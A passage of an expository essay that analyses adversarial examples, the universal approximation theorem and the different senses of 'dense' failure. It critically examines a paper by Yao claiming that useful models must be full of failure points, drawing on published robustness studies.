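# Do adversarial examples show that universal function approximators cannot be made robust?

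## Adversarial examples, universal approximation and three meanings of "dense"

An adversarial example is an input with a small, carefully chosen change that makes a machine-learning model answer wrongly, even though the model answered the original correctly and the correct answer has not changed. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. The original and altered photographs usually look identical to a person. Researchers have produced adversarial examples for nearly every kind of model, and they disagree about whether better methods could remove them or whether they follow from the mathematics of the models.

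The second view often starts from the fact that neural networks are universal approximators, meaning that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some network comes as close to it as desired. This flexibility may itself be the problem. Yao (2025) states this idea most fully in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, concluding that any model expressive enough to be useful must contain "dense" failures. This literature uses "dense" in at least three senses, and the significance of the conclusion depends heavily on which one is meant.

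### What counts as an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported adversarial examples for deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, classified correctly, and searched numerically for the smallest change to each that would make the network output a class they had chosen. In one published set, AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

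Random changes of that size do almost nothing, because the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On small images of handwritten digits, the same researchers added random noise about sixteen times larger than their chosen perturbations. The noise made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly, compared with 0% under the chosen perturbations.

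Calling a change "small" requires a way to measure it. An image is a list of numbers, and so is a perturbation. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is its largest entry, ignoring sign. The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite ways. A 32 by 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing one of them from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of size 1 in both norms. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of only 0.03 in ℓ∞ but about 1.7 in ℓ2.

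The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change allowed. For small colour images it is usually 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so every pixel value may change by up to eight brightness steps. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason for a stricter limit. An 8-bit image file discards all detail finer than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller differences. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, with a perturbation about as large as the smallest bit of such a file. This argument does not cover changes of eight steps, which are allowed because people still see the same object.

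It is less obvious what the model's new answer should be compared with. Write f for the model, c for the true label, x for the original input and x′ for an input within distance ε of it. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions then in use into three:

- **Change of prediction:** f(x′) ≠ f(x). The model's answer changes, whether or not it was right.
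- **Corrupted instance:** f(x′) ≠ c(x). The model fails to recover the label of the original input.
- **Error region:** f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The model is wrong about the altered input itself.

The three definitions agree if the model is right at x and the true label is the same throughout the ball of radius ε around x, because f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are then all the same label. Otherwise they can differ. For example, suppose a perfect classifier decides whether a number is positive, the input is 0.001 and the radius is 0.01. Moving the input to −0.001 changes the classifier's answer, and the new answer is correct. The first two definitions still count −0.001 as an adversarial example, but the error-region definition doesn't, because under it a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples.

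It can also take far fewer changes to reach an error than to change the prediction. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output "true" when every bit on some list equals 1, on uniformly random strings of bits. Suppose the true rule lists 4 bits and the learned rule lists 100. By their formulas, an attacker must flip 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's prediction, but never more than 5 to reach an input on which the learned rule is wrong. Someone who measured only changes of prediction would think the learned rule very robust.

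For images, the choice of definition matters less. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that the error-region version usually cannot be measured, because nobody has labelled the altered inputs. Experimenters therefore assume that the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. This is nearly always true for accurate classifiers and small radii, and Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, treat the three definitions as nearly equivalent in practice. The sense that matters for robustness is the textbook definition in Petersen and Zech's *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), which requires that x′ lies within the radius, that x and x′ have the same true label, and that the model is right at x and wrong at x′.

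### Scores, kinks and boundaries

Most of the argument concerns ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). Each layer of units feeds into the next, and the last layer produces one score per class. The model's answer is the class with the highest score.

A network with a single input and three units shows the parts. Let

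h(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2).

This function is zero up to x = 0, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1, falls in a straight line to zero at x = 2 and stays there. Its graph looks like a tent. The x-axis splits into four linear regions, on each of which the function is linear. These regions meet at 0, 1 and 2 in kinks, where the slope changes but the value does not jump.

We can use h to define a classifier that returns "inside" when h(x) exceeds 1/2 and "outside" otherwise. The decision boundary, where the output changes, consists of the points 1/2 and 3/2, neither of which is a kink. The kink at x = 1 is where the output "inside" is most secure.

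The margin and the Lipschitz constant together show how secure the classification at x = 1 is. The margin is the gap between the winning score and the runner-up, which here is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify the distance between two inputs; for h it is 1, its steepest slope. Since the winning score starts 1/2 above the runner-up and changes no faster than the input, the classification cannot change until the input has moved by 1/2, which in this case is exactly the distance to the decision boundary.

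These quantities describe the scores. The predicted class jumps at the decision boundary, so no classifier with more than one answer is continuous in the strict sense. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that people who call a classifier "Lipschitz" mean that its score function is. A feed-forward ReLU network always has a finite Lipschitz constant, because each layer has one and the product of these constants is an upper bound for the network's.

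### The universal approximation theorem

Petersen and Zech call a set of functions H a universal approximator if, for any continuous function g on d-dimensional space, any closed and bounded region K and any tolerance τ > 0, H contains a function that differs from g by less than τ at every point of K, not just on average.

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of any finite width, whose units apply a fixed function σ to their weighted sums. If σ is bounded on every bounded interval and continuous except at finitely many points, these networks form a universal approximator if and only if σ is not a polynomial. ReLU is not a polynomial, so ReLU networks qualify. The theorem is a special case of a result by Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken. An earlier version by George Cybenko, presented in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), covers continuous S-shaped units.

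With one input, we can place narrow copies of the tent function side by side along an interval and scale each so that its peak lies on the target function's graph. Their sum is a chain of straight segments joining these peaks. A continuous function on a closed and bounded interval is uniformly continuous, so for any τ > 0 we can space the peaks closely enough that the target varies by less than τ between neighbouring peaks. The chain then stays within τ of the target across the interval. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) names uniform continuity as the basic fact behind many constructive proofs of this kind. For several inputs, Petersen and Zech show that sums of functions, each depending on a single weighted sum w·x, can reproduce every polynomial, and polynomials can approximate every continuous function.

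That last step means that polynomials are universal approximators too, so the property is not unique to neural networks. Universal approximation is also a property of a family of functions, not of any one function in it. A trained network is a single fixed function, close to some targets and far from most others. The family it comes from contains both wildly oscillating functions and constant ones.

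So the theorem guarantees that a good network exists, but it does not bound the number of units, which may be enormous, or restrict what the network does outside K. It also does not imply that training will find the good network, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted while using the theorem to argue in favour of robustness. They observed that a linear model cannot be flat around each training example and still give different examples different answers, whereas a network with a hidden layer can. Deep networks can therefore at least represent functions that resist perturbation. But ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will.

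### The rational-numbers analogy

The idea that failures are dense goes back to the final section of the paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Their networks did well on new test images, yet for every image they tried, they could find a misclassified image very close to it. This left them to explain why such errors almost never turned up in the test set. They suggested, as a possible explanation, that adversarial examples have extremely low probability but are "dense (much like the rational numbers)", though they said that they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

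Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative. It is right on every irrational number and wrong on every rational one. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier scores perfectly on a random test set. Yet every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and the classifier gets all of them wrong.

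The example shows that it is logically possible for a classifier to have perfect test accuracy and still make errors arbitrarily close to every input. Tanay and Griffin object that nothing explains why a deep network would learn such a strange rule, or how the tiny pockets of error would arise. Szegedy and colleagues had offered only the strong non-linearity of deep networks as an explanation. Tanay and Griffin prefer the alternative that an ordinary decision boundary runs close to the data, without any pockets.

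Goodfellow and colleagues had already rejected the analogy on empirical grounds. When they moved an image steadily in a damaging direction, the network misclassified it over long, unbroken stretches. Different networks also often misclassify the same adversarial example, sometimes as the same wrong class, which would be unlikely if each network's errors were isolated points.

### Three meanings of "dense"

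"Dense" can mean any of the following claims about a model's error set, the set of inputs on which its answer differs from the true label.

Failures are *topologically dense* if every input has one within any distance of it, even a billionth of a brightness step. This is the mathematical sense of "dense", in which the rational numbers are dense in the real numbers.

Failures are *ε-dense* if nearly every point has one within a fixed distance ε. Attacks suggest that undefended image classifiers have ε-dense failures at radii such as 8/255.

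Failures that are *large by volume* fill most of the space, so that an input picked uniformly at random is probably an error.

These three meanings are not equivalent. The rational numbers are topologically dense but have zero volume. If errors on a line fill an interval of length 0.001 around every multiple of 0.1, they are ε-dense with ε = 0.05, because every point is within 0.05 of an error. But they occupy only 1% of the line, and most points have a clear gap around them. If errors instead fill the unit interval from 0.4 to 1, they make up 60% of its volume, but nearly all of the remaining 40% is more than 0.01 away from any error.

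Authors have switched between these senses without saying so. Szegedy and colleagues named the topological property, but they had observed errors near virtually every test case, which is the ε version. Goodfellow and colleagues, who denied that errors are scattered like the rationals, also wrote that most of the input space consists of adversarial examples and "rubbish" inputs, which is a claim about volume. Part of their evidence came from feeding networks pure noise, where one digit classifier confidently assigned a digit to more than 98% of inputs. That is a real defect, but noise has no correct digit, so these inputs are not adversarial examples as defined above. Yao's paper uses all three senses, describing "dense" singularities, safe regions of almost no volume, and failures near virtually any input.

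The topological sense does not literally apply to stored digital images, because they form a finite grid with gaps of 1/255 between neighbouring values. The ε version does apply. Within 8/255 of a small colour image, each of its 3,072 numbers can take up to 17 values, which gives up to roughly 10 to the power 3,780 images. If a classifier gets even a tiny fraction of these wrong, the original image is vulnerable, although random sampling will hardly ever find an error.

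### Why a correct answer has an error-free ball around it

A short proof shows that if a model has continuous scores and classifies even one ordinary input correctly with a positive margin, its failures cannot be topologically dense.

Let F₁, …, Fₖ be the model's scores, all continuous, and let y be the true class of an input x. Define m(x′) = F_y(x′) − max F_j(x′), where the maximum runs over the classes j other than y. Suppose that m(x) > 0, so the correct class has strictly the highest score at x, and that the true label is y at every point within some distance r₀ > 0 of x. The maximum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous, so m is continuous too. Since m is positive at x, it stays positive within some distance r₁ > 0 of x. Let r be the smaller of r₀ and r₁. At every point closer to x than r, the model's output and the true label are both y, so the model makes no errors there.

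Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, use the same continuity step to show that each training point has a ball around it in which the prediction stays the same, and they regard the rational-numbers hypothesis as refuted. Tanay and Griffin's classifier is an exception only because it is not built on continuous scores with strict margins, and its output is discontinuous at every point of the line.

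Both conditions are needed. There is no margin on the decision boundary, because two scores tie there. The label is not constant at a true border between classes, where a slightly different picture would show something else. The second condition also separates stability from correctness. As Brau and colleagues stress, proving that the prediction cannot change near x does not prove that it is correct.

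Continuity guarantees only that the ball's radius is positive. The radius could be far smaller than a brightness step, so ε-dense failures at 8/255 remain possible. A Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the radius. If the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, the gap between two scores changes by at most √2·L times the distance moved, so r₁ is at least m(x)/(√2·L). Brau and colleagues give the general form; for the ℓ∞ norm, with L measured in that norm, 2 replaces √2.

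For an ordinary network this guarantee can be nearly useless. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds for the Lipschitz constants of AlexNet's eight main layers, which range from 2.75 to 11. Their product, an upper bound on L, is about 790,000. Even without counting the network's normalisation steps, a margin of 10 would then guarantee a ball of radius only about 0.000009. The true ball may be much larger, since L may be well below this bound, and a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist. A successful attack puts an upper limit on the radius, because the ball cannot extend past the nearest known error, and in AlexNet an imperceptible change was enough to cause an error.

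## The argument that useful models must be full of failure points

In the paper, posted in July 2025, Yao argues that any model flexible enough to be useful contains a dense set of instabilities, so nobody can ever control it perfectly. Yao applies this claim to every universal approximator and counts all the major kinds of neural network among them. Yao compares the result to the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion.

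Yao calls the failure points "catastrophes". The paper relies on the terms "(ε, δ)-catastrophic" and "(ε, δ)-safe" but defines neither. Yao's usage suggests that a catastrophe is a point where a tiny change in input causes a large change in output. A catastrophe need not be an error, because even a perfect classifier changes its answer abruptly at the true border between two classes.

### The three supports

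Yao measures the expressive power of ReLU networks by counting their linear regions. A network with more regions can represent more complicated functions, but it also has more kinks between regions, which Yao treats as the catastrophes. On this view, expressive power and the density of failures are the same quantity, so they can only grow together. Yao estimates that over 90% of modern universal approximators are built on piecewise-linear networks.

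Networks built from smooth units have no kinks, so Yao analyzes them with singularity theory, which studies the points where the derivative of a smooth map loses rank. If the map has a single output, these are the points where its gradient is zero. Yao cites a theorem of Whitney's to support the claim that almost every smooth function is dense with singularities, and equates these singularities with catastrophes too.

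The remaining support is empirical, and Yao describes it in three different ways. In the abstract, Yao takes the universal existence of adversarial examples as evidence that real-world tasks are themselves unstable. In the introduction, Yao cites the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a network's output responds to small changes in its parameters. Yao notes that its largest eigenvalue is typically a million to a hundred million times its smallest, and infers extreme sensitivity. But adversarial examples come from changing the input, not the parameters, and Yao moves from one to the other in a single sentence. In the conclusion, Yao cites "generalization gaps", meaning regions that the training data did not cover.

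### The four steps of the main theorem

Yao's central result, the Universal Approximator Catastrophe Theorem, has a four-step proof:

1. **Generic functions are catastrophic.** Almost every smooth function is dense with singularities. The premise is Whitney's theorem, as Yao reads it.
2. **Real-world tasks are catastrophic.** Models for all sorts of tasks have adversarial examples, so the functions that solve these tasks must be unstable, and a useful model has to learn the instabilities. The premise is an inference from the errors of models to the nature of tasks.
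3. **Universal approximators can represent catastrophic functions.** They can approximate any continuous function, which includes the unstable ones. The premise is the universal approximation theorem.
4. **No model is both useful and safe.** A useful model needs the capability to approximate catastrophic functions, and therefore it exhibits dense catastrophic failures. Yao offers no new premise here, but the step needs one, namely that a model with this capability also behaves that way.

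The theorem depends on the claim that real-world tasks are catastrophic, unless the step from capability to behaviour works without it. The other premises establish only that most functions are unstable and that large networks can represent them, which does not show that any particular useful network is unstable. In Yao's strong form of the claim, a useful model must copy the instabilities of its task. The conclusion follows from that alone, without Whitney's theorem or universal approximation.

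### What a model can represent and what it computes

A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display can show 100 million different whole numbers. All but one of them are wrong answers to 2 + 2, yet the calculator still shows 4. A ten-digit display would multiply the possible wrong answers by a hundred without making any sum come out wrong.

Yao's step from capability to behaviour has the same gap. Universal approximation is a property of a family of networks, but Yao draws a conclusion about every useful network in that family. Yao gets from one to the other by using "universal approximator" for both the family and a single trained model. The clearest example is in a survey of architectures, where Yao notes that sufficiently large feedforward networks are universal approximators and concludes directly that they exhibit dense catastrophic failures. Yao argues the same way about convolutional,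 recurrent, transformer and graph networks and, in a series of corollaries, about any AI system that would check or repair another.

Some people also use the universal approximation theorem to argue that a large enough network can be intelligent, because intelligent behaviour is a function and networks can approximate any function. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) answers that the theorem does not ensure that training will find such a network. For the same reason, the theorem does not ensure that training will find an unstable network.

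Yao also links capability to behaviour through a separate theorem, which states that once networks are allowed to be large enough, one chosen at random almost certainly has catastrophes nearly everywhere. If that were true, safe networks would be very rare. But training does not choose a function at random, and even networks with random parameters do not behave like typical functions.

The clearest evidence on this comes from transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and a simple task called parity, which is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so no function of a bit string is more sensitive. The usual measure is average sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all inputs. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) explains that average sensitivity grows in proportion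 to string length for parity, but only with the square root of the length for majority, the task of deciding whether 1s outnumber 0s. For strings of 101 bits, it is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority.

With the right parameters, a transformer can compute parity, a function whose output changes whenever any single input bit flips, but in practice transformers consistently fail to learn it. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that transformers whose output depends on many parts of the input occupy isolated points in parameter space, which biases training towards less sensitive functions. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved that a transformer with random parameters almost surely computes a function with some low-sensitivity inputs, where few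 single-bit flips change the output. Parity has no such inputs, so a random transformer almost never computes it, and functions without them are provably unlearnable in their setting.

ReLU networks show a similar pattern. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews work that counted their linear regions and found that typical networks have far fewer than the architecture permits, both before and after training.

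None of this makes trained networks safe. The transformer theorems cover functions of bits, and a function can be stable on average and still have weak spots. Random noise barely affects image classifiers, for example, but chosen perturbations defeat them. A preference for simple functions can even do harm. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that settle on trivial shortcuts until more data rules them out. The calculator comparison also has a limit, because engineers designed the calculator's circuits to give the right answer, whereas training only fits a network to examples. The gap does show that we cannot infer a network's failures from the list of functions it might have computed, and have to look at what training produces.

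### The Impossibility Sandwich

Yao adds a quantitative argument called the "Impossibility Sandwich". Let C₀ be the greatest complexity a network can have and still be safe, and let C_min be the least complexity it needs to be useful. If C_min is larger than C₀, no network can be both safe and useful.

The argument is logically valid, provided both numbers measure complexity in the same unit and both limits hold for every network. If the limit C₀ held only for most networks, a rare network above it could still be safe and useful.

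Yao derives C₀ from a formula for the density of catastrophes in ReLU networks, where complexity is a count of neurons or parameters. In the worked example, each input is two numbers, the perturbation is 0.001, and at most 1% of the input space may be catastrophic. The resulting limit on complexity is about 0.000028. Since a network cannot have less than one parameter, this limit rules out every network, useful or not, which makes the comparison with C_min redundant. It also rules out a network whose final-layer weights are all zero, although such a network gives the same answer to every input and so cannot be unstable anywhere.

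Yao then applies this figure to real systems. By that figure, GPT-4, which Yao credits with about 10¹² parameters, is 10¹⁷ times too complex to be safe, and the image classifier ResNet-152, with about 10⁸, is 10¹³ times too complex. But C₀ depends on the number of inputs, d. In Yao's formula it is proportional to δ^(d−1) · d!, where δ is the size of the perturbation. With δ = 0.001, this factor is 0.002 for two inputs. A standard input to ResNet-152 is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, for which the factor exceeds 10 to the power 262,000. With the correct d, Yao's formula sets a limit above the complexity of any network anyone could build.

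Yao argues that C_min must be large but never gives it a value. Yao's reason is that complex tasks have high mutual information between inputs and outputs, meaning that knowing the input removes a lot of uncertainty about the output. But mutual information is measured in bits, and Yao gives no rule for converting bits into neurons or parameters.

It is hard to see what the rule would be, because mutual information is a poor guide to how large a network must be. If the task is to return a million random bits unchanged, the mutual information is a million bits, but the instruction "copy the input" takes almost no space to store. Image classification is the reverse, with little mutual information but large networks. ResNet-152 in its usual form chooses among 1,000 classes, so the mutual information between image and label cannot exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however difficult the images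 are. Useful networks surely have to be fairly large, but Yao's argument doesn't establish how large, and without a sound C₀ there is nothing to compare that size with.

### Yao's explanation of why networks work

If nearly every input were a potential disaster, neural networks should be useless, and Yao takes up this objection directly. The answer is that networks can be "functionally useful" while remaining "fundamentally uncontrollable", because most of their failures are latent. Yao gives three reasons:

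- Catastrophes are dense in the full input space, but real data lie on much thinner sets within it. A random input is therefore unlikely to trigger a failure, although an attacker can find one easily.
- Many tasks, such as classifying images or generating text, tolerate some errors.
- Training favours regions of the parameter space that are locally stable on the training data, with no guarantee for other data.

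The point about thin sets seems to conflict with the rest of the paper. Elsewhere Yao concludes that a large enough model could fail at nearly any input, and puts the density of catastrophes in GPT-4 at essentially 1, which means that an input drawn at random from the whole space would nearly always be a catastrophe. The two statements are compatible if "a random input" means a random piece of real data. But a thin set has practically no volume, so failures could fill almost the whole space and still lie far from the data. Even if Yao's density claims are correct, we could then infer nothing from them about the inputs that people actually use, or about the small neighbourhoods around those inputs where adversarial examples occur.

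If a task tolerates some error, a model can smooth over the task's sharpest details and still be useful. This weakens the claim that a useful model must copy the task's instabilities.

The remark about training is the largest concession. The main theorem needs the premise that a network's ability to represent unstable functions determines what it does once trained, and that premise fails if training prefers stable solutions. Yao even suggests, as a direction for future research, that new ways of regularising the Fisher information matrix could make models more stable and robust.

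The remaining claim is that some inputs will always trigger unpredictable and possibly dangerous behaviour, and that good results on familiar data do not rule this out. This is a reasonable worry, especially where someone is searching for such inputs, but it is far weaker than the thesis that useful models must be full of failure points. The claim would still be true of a model that had one obscure bad input and was strongly robust around every input that matters.

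### The Alignment Trap and the published responses

Yao published a related paper, *The Alignment Trap*, earlier in 2025. The published responses are to that paper, and the July paper appears to have received none.

Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, summarises the earlier paper as five impossibility results. One is that safe policies (rules for choosing actions) make up a set of measure zero among all policies. Another is that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, which means roughly that a counterexample can quickly prove a policy unsafe, but nobody knows an efficient method that confirms safety in every case. Spizzirri accepts the results but attributes them to safety specifications that stay fixed while the world changes, and leaves open whether the results would still hold for a specification that keeps adapting. Spizzirri also objects that Yao ends with a trilemma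 and no constructive alternative. The July paper also ends with a trilemma: limit capability, accept dense failures, or develop new paradigms. Yao does not describe these paradigms in any detail.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites the coNP-completeness result with approval as one of several limits on any general procedure for certifying AI systems. Großmann adds that these are worst-case results and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. The difficulty of verification doesn't support the July paper's conclusion that failures are dense, because a system can be free of failures even if nobody can prove it efficiently.

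## Do adversarial examples show that the tasks themselves are unstable?

Yao's main theorem depends on the premise that adversarial examples prove real-world tasks to be unstable, so that a useful model must reproduce the instability. But an altered image counts as an adversarial example only if its true label stays the same while the model's answer changes. A model that matched the task exactly would classify both images correctly. AlexNet, for example, labeled slightly altered photographs of other things "ostrich", though they looked no more like ostriches than before. Such cases show that the model is more sensitive than the task, and collecting more of them would not show that the task is unstable.

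This objection doesn't rule out a weaker version of the premise. The true border between classes may be so intricate that any learned border must deviate from it, and adversarial examples may occur where it does. If so, they should lie close to places where the true label changes, which researchers can check.

### Tasks whose labels do flip

Some tasks are unstable. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and moving a decimal point changes a price tenfold. An extreme case is predicting the result of Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated correction. The equation z³ = 1 has three solutions among the complex numbers, and the method reaches one of them from almost every starting point. The borders between the regions that lead to different solutions form a fractal, and arbitrarily close to any border point there are starting points that lead to each of the three. A model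 that predicts the solution accurately would have to change its answer abruptly and often.

But those changes of answer would be correct, so they would not be adversarial examples. To show that a task is unstable, someone has to label the altered inputs and find that the labels have changed.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for "invariance-based" adversarial examples on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In these examples, a small change alters the true label but not the model's answer. They show that the model is too insensitive, whereas ordinary adversarial examples show that it is too sensitive. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but overly insensitive models still answered "3".

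The researchers altered the digits in two ways. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training set for the digit of another class that most closely matched it after small rotations and shifts, and used that digit to guide the alteration. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit on the size of the change. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of these people gave the digit the same new label.

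| Largest change to any pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Label changed, made by program | Label changed, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All the evaluators gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits. Another attack limited the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. It changed the labels of 55 out of 100 digits, typically by altering about 25 of their 784 pixels.

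So labels can change within a radius that researchers use. One of the robust models in the study had been trained to keep its answer constant under changes of up to 0.3, and at that radius at least a fifth of the digits can become a different digit. But 0.3 is a large change, about 77 brightness steps out of 255, compared with the usual eight for small colour images. Smaller changes may be enough to alter the label of a photograph. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people who were labelling CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and an example in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print.

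### Models that miss real changes of label

Tramèr and colleagues then tested models on the digits whose labels had changed. With perturbations of up to 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with the new human labels 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a model designed to resist attacks, agreed only 8% of the time. In general, the larger the perturbations a model had been trained to withstand, the more of these label changes it missed. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped but did not solve the problem.

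Another model came with a proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could alter the model's correct answer. On the 100 program-made digits at that radius, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, it matched them 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, and that answer is wrong if the change has turned a 3 into a 5.

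These results count against the other half of Yao's premise, that a useful model must reproduce any instabilities in its task. Here the true label does change near ordinary digits, and models with high test accuracy miss most of the changes. These errors barely affect test accuracy because the test set rarely includes digits altered in this way. MNIST consists of centred, cleaned-up digits, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large set of this kind might not contain their altered ones. A model can therefore score very well without learning exactly where a 3 turns into a 5.

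Tramèr and colleagues are pessimistic about requiring a model to give the same answer for every change within a fixed radius. In a photograph from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple by a change of ℓ2 length 19. Random noise of the same length left the bird easy to recognise. A radius of 19 therefore forces the model to ignore the pineapple, while a smaller one permits errors under harmless noise. They prove that constructing a distance measure without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task. This limits what fixed radii can achieve, but it does not show that every classifier must be fragile, since a perfect classifier would make neither kind of error.

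### How far apart differently labelled images are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images with different labels come to each other in four standard datasets. They call data "r-separated" if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, so that balls of radius r around them do not overlap. For every training and test image, they found the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label.

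| Dataset | Smallest gap from test to training set | Smallest gap within the training set | Perturbation radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Every gap is at least three times the radius. For Restricted ImageNet the training gap is 36 times the radius, partly because the radius is small, but the gap would still be almost six times a radius of 8/255. To get these figures, Yang and colleagues excluded a few images. They removed three of the 73,257 images in SVHN: copies of one image with conflicting labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet contained three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

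In the same study, an ordinarily trained network classified 93.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031. These changes were much smaller than the distance between differently labelled images, since no test image had a differently labelled training image within 0.22. A network trained on the same data with the most successful robust training method classified 52% correctly under the same attack, although its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 85%. Both networks had the same task, so the task alone cannot explain why the first failed on every image.

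However, the measured gaps do not show where the true border between classes lies. A dataset contains only a tiny sample of the possible images, and adding more can shrink the smallest gap but never widen it. On MNIST, no two differently labelled training digits are closer than 0.737, yet people saw a new digit in about a quarter of the hand-made alterations of at most 0.3. A single very different pixel is also enough to create a large gap in the ℓ∞ norm, so two photographs of the same dog taken a second apart would often be far apart.

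Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on all the images the datasets represent. They argue that close pairs with different labels must be rare, since almost none turn up in the test sets. That seems right for these curated collections, and it is enough for their proof that an accurate and robust classifier exists when differently labeled examples are separated in this way. The rarity of close pairs also makes the weaker version of Yao's premise unlikely for images like these, at the usual radii.

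*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports the same kind of measurement for 13 datasets of other kinds. Eight were fully separated, but five contained examples with very similar features and different labels. In the worst of these, 32% of the examples had to be removed to leave the rest separated. Gaps as small as a few hundred-thousandths counted as separation. Examples with similar features can have different labels because the data leave out relevant information. If two loan applicants have identical records and only one repays, any classifier that uses only the records and gives one answer per record must get one of them wrong, even without a perturbation.

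### The Fisher information matrix

Yao also argues for unstable tasks from the Fisher information matrix. Consider a model that assigns a probability p(y | x; θ) to each output y, given an input x and parameters θ. A small change dθ in the parameters changes these probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, puts the average change at about ½ dθᵀF dθ, where

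F = E[∇_θ log p(y | x; θ) ∇_θ log p(y | x; θ)ᵀ]

and the average E runs over inputs and over the model's own outputs. Each eigenvector of F is a direction in which the parameters can move, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the outputs respond.

Yao claims that a complex task forces some parameters to become extremely sensitive and leaves others redundant. This would explain the wide spread of eigenvalues, with ratios of up to a hundred million. Yao holds that such a spread guarantees catastrophic behaviour, and cites *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2018) as evidence that all high-performing networks trained on real tasks have it.

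Karakida and colleagues proved their theorems about eigenvalues for networks with random parameters and random inputs, without any real task. As the width M of the layers grows, the average eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to 1/M and the largest grows in proportion to M, so doubling the width quadruples the ratio between them. Numerical experiments confirmed this for three kinds of network, including one made only of linear units, whose output is a linear function of its input and so has no kinks or sudden changes. A wide spread of eigenvalues can therefore arise without a complex task or abrupt changes in the network's output.

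The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest is a poor statistic. If we compute F from T sample inputs for a network with C outputs, at most C·T eigenvalues can be nonzero. For a network with a million parameters and ten outputs, measured on 1,000 inputs, at least 990,000 eigenvalues are zero, so the ratio has no finite value. A zero eigenvalue means that a small change to the parameters in the corresponding direction has essentially no effect on the outputs for those inputs, so it isn't a sign of instability.

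Yao replies that small eigenvalues make the natural gradient explode. The natural gradient is a training method that multiplies each update by the inverse of F, and Karakida and colleagues agree that eigenvalues near zero can make it very unstable. Engineers handle this by adding a damping term. The instability is a problem for training with that method and is irrelevant to how a finished network responds to an altered image.

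### Steep in the parameters, flat in the input

A model with two parameters, a and b, shows why the two kinds of sensitivity are different. Let

f(x) = 100a + 0.01bx,

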